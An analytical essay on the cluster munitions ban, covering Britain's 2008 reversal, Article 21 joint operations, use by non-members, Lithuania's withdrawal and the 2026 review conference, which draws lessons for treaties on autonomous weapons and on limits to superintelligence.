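Britain called the process "foolhardy" in 2006, joined it in February 2007 and accepted a full ban in Dublin in May 2008. In between, it gave up two older types of cluster munition but insisted on keeping two others, the M85 and the M73. Helicopters fire the M73 in rockets, and Britain said it was different because the crew aims directly at a target.

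Britain had accepted the test of unacceptable harm and claimed that its remaining weapons passed. After Vienna, that claim was hard to defend for the M85, because the evidence concerned the model Britain owned. There was no comparable field study of harm from the M73, but the draft treaty already banned it, so Britain had to justify keeping it. The fact that it was a direct-fire weapon was not enough to persuade the conference. On 21 May, the third day in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown asked the Ministry of Defence to reassess both weapons for risk to civilians, and the following week Britain gave them up.

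Petrova studied the British reversal through 22 interviews and her observation of the conferences. She concludes that the process gradually left Britain without an argument it could defend. Political scientists call this rhetorical entrapment, in which a government endorses a principle and others then hold it to that principle in public until refusing would damage it more than complying. Interviews are a good way to learn how officials experienced that pressure, but after a popular treaty, officials may prefer to remember yielding to arguments.

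The timing counts against the alternative explanation that officials were simply persuaded. Des Browne, the defence secretary, was still defending the M85 at a breakfast with campaigners in late January 2008, and British diplomats defended it again at the Wellington conference in February, two months after the study appeared.

Domestic politics is a more plausible explanation. Just before the Dublin conference, campaigners commissioned a poll of nearly 2,000 British adults, in which almost 80 per cent said the government should support a ban. Brown's party was also about to lose a by-election in a seat it had held by 7,000 votes. The conference's Irish chair, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, became convinced beforehand that politicians, as distinct from diplomats, wanted to sign if they could.

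The ban may also have weakened Britain's forces less than the ministry claimed. On the day the conference opened, several retired generals wrote to *The Times* urging Britain to give up its remaining cluster munitions. Landmine Action had suggested the letter, but the generals could speak about military need with an authority that campaigners lacked. Britain also obtained a rule on joint operations with non-members, which made it easier to join a treaty that the United States rejected.

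Petrova's explanation seems the best account of why Britain could not keep the M85 and the M73 while joining the treaty. It explains less well why Britain did not refuse to join, since governments often hold positions they cannot defend. The United States and Russia faced the same evidence and kept their weapons. Lacking a good argument mattered to Britain because Brown had publicly promised a ban on weapons that cause unacceptable harm and wanted credit for delivering it. A campaign that shows a government cannot defend its weapons can probably make it give them up only if it already wants to be part of a ban.

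### Why autonomous weapons are a harder target

In a 2020 article, Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns to ban landmines and blinding lasers. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had brought them into general use, so a campaign can win without thousands of victims. Rosert and Sauer nevertheless concluded that Stop Killer Robots was copying earlier campaigns too closely.

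Their first reason is that autonomous weapons do not form a clear category. A landmine is a recognisable object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that soldiers may be able to switch on and off. An autonomous drone may look identical to a remotely controlled one. Defining the whole category and then arguing over exceptions would be awkward, because a broad definition would also cover defensive systems that have shot down incoming missiles for decades. States that own these systems would have a much better case for an exception than Britain had for the M85.

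Autonomous weapons also cause no characteristic injury. Mines tear off limbs and lasers blind people, and both injuries are easy to imagine. A missile causes the same injuries whether a person or a computer chose the target.

Rosert and Sauer's third objection is to the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants and would therefore break the law. Engineers may reduce that problem, and each improvement would weaken the case for a ban. Cluster munition owners also promised that better technology would solve the problem with their weapons, and the campaign won because that technology, the M85, failed in Lebanon. Campaigners against autonomous weapons cannot count on a similar failure.

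Rosert and Sauer therefore recommend putting human dignity first. On this view, letting a machine decide to kill a person is wrong because it treats the person as an object. That objection would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier, so improving its accuracy would not answer it. But the argument may not persuade a defence ministry that believes the machine would save lives, and it is not obvious that dying in an ordinary artillery barrage is more dignified than being killed by such a machine.

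They also suggest replacing a ban on a category of weapons with a duty to keep weapons under human control. The NGO Article 36 had already introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to mean that people must keep real control over each attack. Such a duty shifts the burden of proof to states without defining a category, since a state would have to show that its commanders controlled whatever weapon they used.

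Stop Killer Robots was moving this way before the article appeared, and included such a duty in its 2019 outline of a treaty. It now seeks bans on autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and rules to preserve human control over the rest. The campaign has taken up much of the advice on design but kept the word "ban". In 2020 only 30 members of the CCW backed a ban. Far more countries now support a binding instrument of some kind, though that is a looser commitment.

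Recent wars have made autonomous weapons less hypothetical, but they have not produced anything like the M85 study. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had chosen and killed a person on its own. In Ukraine, drones can complete an attack after jamming cuts the connection, usually against a target that a person has picked. Journalists have reported that Israel used software to suggest targets in Gaza and that people approved the strikes, sometimes after very little checking. Those reports are evidence of how limited human control can become, but the software is not an autonomous weapon as the campaign defines it.

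Such evidence is also harder for NGOs to collect. A deminer in Lebanon could identify an M85 by its fuze and photograph it, but the only record, if any, of whether a computer or a person selected a target is in the attacker's own data. A legal duty of human control would be hard to check for the same reason. King and colleagues objected to a 1 per cent failure limit partly because nobody outside the armies and manufacturers could check compliance, and "meaningful" control would be harder to measure than a dud rate. Unless a treaty gave outsiders access to records of how people had approved attacks, each army would largely be judging its own compliance.

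## Getting results when the major powers stay out

### The exception for American allies

Many of the governments that negotiated the ban expected to keep fighting beside American forces, which had no plans to give up cluster munitions. The treaty forbids members to assist with any banned activity, so without an exception, an officer who planned a joint operation or a crew that refuelled an American bomber might have broken the law. Article 21 lets members' forces take part in operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions, but it requires members to discourage other states from using them. A member still may not use, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly ask for their use when it alone controls the choice of munition.

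The NGOs considered this the worst part of the treaty. One country rarely has sole control over the choice of weapon in a joint operation, so a commander can stay within the rules by asking an ally for an air strike without naming the bomb. The article also leaves unclear whether a member may let an ally store cluster munitions on its territory or carry them across it. Human Rights Watch argues that the ban on assistance rules out both, while Australia's 2012 law implementing the treaty expressly permits both. During the negotiations, Mali argued against including the article, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

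The exception probably allowed several of the United States' closest allies to join, and they then destroyed large stockpiles. But it also means the treaty requires them to do little about American cluster munitions beyond speaking against them.

### What members and non-members have done

The ban now has 112 members, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German edition of the campaign's annual findings, reports that 42 members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. At the failure rate of about 10 per cent that King and colleagues found in Lebanon, firing them all would have left roughly 18 million duds. The harm avoided was certainly much smaller, because armies would never have fired them all and many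 were old enough to need replacing anyway. But Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since 2008.

Mali may be the first exception. Someone used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026, but the campaign's researchers could not confirm who. Mine Action Review, which monitors clearance, thinks the weapons may have come from Africa Corps, a Russian force that supports Mali's army. In its view, Mali would have broken the treaty even if Africa Corps fired them.

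Results are much worse outside the treaty. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. The mine clearance charity MAG (2026) puts the total at nearly 240 per cent more than in 2024. New attacks, rather than old unexploded munitions, caused 946 of the casualties, all in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which is a member of the treaty. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used the weapons. Mines Action Canada (2026) lists nine countries with evidence of new production, including two NATO members, Poland and Romania.

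Even the members' own clean-up has depended partly on the United States, which has not joined the ban. The US froze its foreign aid in February 2025, which disrupted clearance in Southeast Asia, and later ended grants that had paid for clearance teams in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan. Only one member, Bosnia and Herzegovina, finished clearing its land between 2021 and 2026.

### Ukraine, Lithuania and the 2026 review conference

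The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in the summer of 2023, on condition that Ukraine used them outside populated areas, as Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions* notes. Washington said it was sending them because ordinary shells were running short, and that their failure rate was no more than 2.35 per cent, the kind of test figure that had proved so misleading for the M85. The 2025 Monitor counted at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*, some of them apparently through Germany, which is a member of the convention. Britain, Canada and Spain publicly opposed the use of the weapons, which arguably met their duty under Article 21 but had few consequences for Washington.

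A plan that the State Department described to Congress in August 2026 tests the treaty more directly. Under it, Turkish, American and Bulgarian companies would move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine. Bulgaria is a member of the treaty, so it has to penalise banned activity by people under its jurisdiction. Article 21 covers military cooperation with non-members, but applying it to a private company's arms shipment would be a stretch.

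Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the treaty in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that it could not safely give up a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine. The ICRC said no state had ever withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty before, and regretted that Lithuania had ignored the other members' request to reconsider. The treaty's rules give a threatened state a reason to leave early, because a member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over.

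No other member has followed so far, but the countries most likely to do so never joined the ban on cluster munitions. These are Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Poland, which left the landmine ban soon afterwards because of Russia.

The members held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026. The conference presidency had circulated a draft, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). In it, members regretted the withdrawal, condemned use "by any actor" and conceded that membership had grown more slowly than expected. Only three states had joined in five years. Governments agreed on a new five-year action plan, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026).

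The head of Cambodia's mine action centre later confirmed that the conference had condemned all use of cluster munitions (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use*, 2026). He also accused Thailand of scattering 6 to 7 million submunitions over Cambodia, including M85s, though that figure comes from one side of the conflict. Cambodia was an early volunteer in the Oslo Process but never joined the treaty.

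### The weaker protocol of 2011

The countries that joined the ban have defended its standard more successfully than they have spread it. In 2011, the United States and others promoted a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed newer ones with a safeguard such as a self-destruct device. States could have kept using many of the newer ones without a safeguard for up to 12 years. The American delegation argued that a modest rule binding the largest owners would do more for civilians than a strict one they would never accept.

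This was a serious argument, and some states that had joined the ban were willing to accept it. The Red Cross, UN agencies and the NGOs opposed the draft. They feared that governments would, for the first time, adopt a weaker humanitarian rule after a stronger one, and that any army could then call its newer cluster munitions lawful under a UN treaty. Under the consensus rule, Costa Rica and the states it spoke for could block the draft by withholding their consent.

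The episode suggests that the ban troubled some of the states outside it, since they spent four years trying to negotiate a more lenient treaty. The smaller states denied them that legal cover but obtained no restraint in return. In 2008 the United States had adopted a policy of giving up, by the end of 2018, all cluster munitions with failure rates above 1 per cent. With no treaty to prevent it, the Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017.

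### Whether the ban restrains states that never joined

The political scientist Adam Bower has made the fullest argument that such treaties influence states that don't join them. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), based mainly on the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court, he argues that a treaty with many members changes what counts as acceptable conduct for all states. Some non-members that want good relations with the members then change their behaviour without accepting a legal duty, and others at least feel obliged to justify what they do.

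Some of the evidence on cluster munitions fits this. In the 15 years between the treaty taking effect and September 2025, only ten countries used the weapons (UN News, 2025). Israel and Cambodia, both non-members, protested when others allegedly used cluster munitions against them (Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025). In December 2025, 25 non-members voted for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. Nash's NGO Article 36 argues in *Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs* that critics should compare today's use with what would have happened without a treaty. That is the right comparison, although nobody can observe how much the weapons would have been used without one.

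The objection is that states at war keep whatever weapons they find useful. On this view, the ban attracted countries that did not expect to need cluster munitions, and countries outside it complied only while they did not need them either. Protests are weak evidence of the ban's influence because any government will object to being bombed, and so are votes for a resolution because they require little of a state.

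Counting the countries that use cluster munitions cannot settle the matter, because most countries are at peace most of the time. The informative cases are non-members at war that own cluster munitions and have a good military use for them. It would support Bower if such a state held back and its internal records showed that officials feared the reaction of allies, and the objection if the state's use rose and fell with its supply of other ammunition, whatever the treaty's members said. A member's behaviour in a major war would also be informative, because Britain, France and Germany have not fought one since giving up their stocks.

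American conduct gives some support to both sides. The United States hardly used cluster munitions in the 20 years after it invaded Iraq in 2003, but for most of that time it was fighting insurgents, against whom area weapons are of limited use. It waited about 16 months after Russia's full-scale invasion before sending any to Ukraine, and then attached conditions and quoted a failure rate. It seems to have expected criticism, but it still sent them once ordinary shells ran short.

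The ban therefore seems to make using cluster munitions more politically damaging, but not enough to deter a government in a serious war. Even that effect may be shrinking. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, five years after announcing that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. Three months later the United States voted against the annual UN resolution on the ban for the first time, and Russia cast the only other vote against.

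### Autonomous weapons without their developers

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also start without major powers, since Russia and the United States are developing such weapons and resisted a negotiating mandate in November 2026. It could still do some good, as the cluster munitions ban has, because each member that kept people in control of its attacks would reduce the risk its own forces pose to civilians, whatever other states did.

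Members might find that harder to sustain. Cluster munitions were an ageing weapon for many Western armies, whereas autonomy may determine which side shoots first, or whether a drone still works after jamming cuts its radio link. A country that feared an attack by such drones could reason as Lithuania did, or could refuse to join at all, as Lithuania's neighbours did with cluster munitions.

Some writers think middle powers have leverage over AI that they lacked over cluster munitions in 2008. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), argues that the United States cannot build military AI alone because it depends on other countries for chips and other infrastructure. It suggests that partners promote shared standards through Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure those supplies. In one of its examples, the AI company Anthropic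 refused in February 2026 to remove safeguards from its models for the Pentagon. The refusal led to an official ban, yet Anthropic's model Claude remained part of targeting operations in Iran. JIIA takes this as a sign that no one party is in control. The example also somewhat weakens the case for leverage, because it shows that a supplier's objection may change little once the armed forces rely on the product.

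### Two proposals for the most advanced AI

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including former heads of state such as Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Chinese institutions. The organisers suggest possible red lines, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but the campaign endorses none of them. It claims no power to compel anyone, and argues that even rival governments share an interest in preventing disasters that cross borders.

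The call does not mention cluster munitions, but it resembles the Oslo Declaration, which also left open exactly what states would prohibit. But 46 governments signed at Oslo and Norway then kept calling meetings, while the call's signatories are individuals and organisations who cannot negotiate a treaty. The organisers were more specific a year later, when they urged limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

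Governments have moved some way in this direction. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They are the nearest thing yet to a core group, but they have not set a date to negotiate such a body. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the French president's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French group that helped organise the red lines campaign, complained that the call lacked enforcement. By late November the UN Secretary-General was asking for safeguards within a year, a timetable that runs well past the campaign's deadline, according to *UN chief urges nations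 to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026).

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a much more forceful coalition. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, co-wrote the paper, and no government appears to have adopted its proposal. The coalition would aim to stop anyone, including superpowers, from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, the members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

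The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The usual Western middle powers could not meet the population condition on their own. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have fewer than 800 million people between them, and the threshold is about 1.6 billion. The coalition would need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, and so would have to offer those countries something. Dória and de Carvalho saw this weakness in Carney's appeal to middle powers.

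### When one developer stays outside

The proposal's summary cites the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons as precedents for trade restrictions but does not mention cluster munitions. The comparison is still useful because the cluster munitions ban produces its benefits differently from an agreement on superintelligence. When Britain destroyed its M85s, civilians became safer from British submunitions even though Russia kept its own. A country that renounces superintelligence is not protected if a company elsewhere builds a system that nobody can control. Most middle powers also have no leading AI developer to restrain, so they have little to give up.

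The problem affects some red lines more than others. A state that forbids AI systems to impersonate people, or keeps them away from its own nuclear weapons, reduces a danger whether or not others copy it. The problem is most serious for limits on building the most powerful systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that if only cautious countries stop, others will carry on. It therefore starts with the United States and China, and expects them to bring in or suppress everyone else. Alfour and the other authors disagree with the institute about who should move first, but they call their plan complementary to verification rules of the kind it proposes. Their coalition is meant to pressure reluctant countries into accepting such rules.

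Supporters of a middle-power coalition reply that it would use sanctions because setting an example by renunciation would not be enough. The threshold, they argue, spares the first signatories heavy losses while they are still too few to have any effect. As more countries join, staying outside becomes more damaging, until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first. Others add that few countries make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a coalition that controlled these supplies could detect and obstruct a developer elsewhere. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that stopping must go against a state's own interest. If the leading countries came to fear losing control of the technology, a coalition would need much less coercion.

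The point about chips has some merit, because the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules already cover some chip-making equipment produced abroad. In June 2026 an American directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A coalition that cut off the United States could expect to be cut off in return. Forethought, a research group, recommends a less confrontational approach, in which middle powers keep enough economic and military leverage to insist that any superintelligence refuse to crush them. That approach would accept the development of superintelligence, which Alfour and the other authors want to prevent.

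They concede that timing is critical, because even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower once it believes that superintelligence is close and would bring total victory. The coalition against cluster munitions never faced this difficulty, since no government expected to dominate the world by keeping those weapons.

The cluster munitions coalition also did not ask its members to punish anyone. Article 21 exists because allies of the United States would not let a ban interfere with joint operations, and when the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, those allies only issued statements. The middle-power proposal would require many of the same governments to embargo the United States, which protects them, and as a last resort to claim a right to use force against it.
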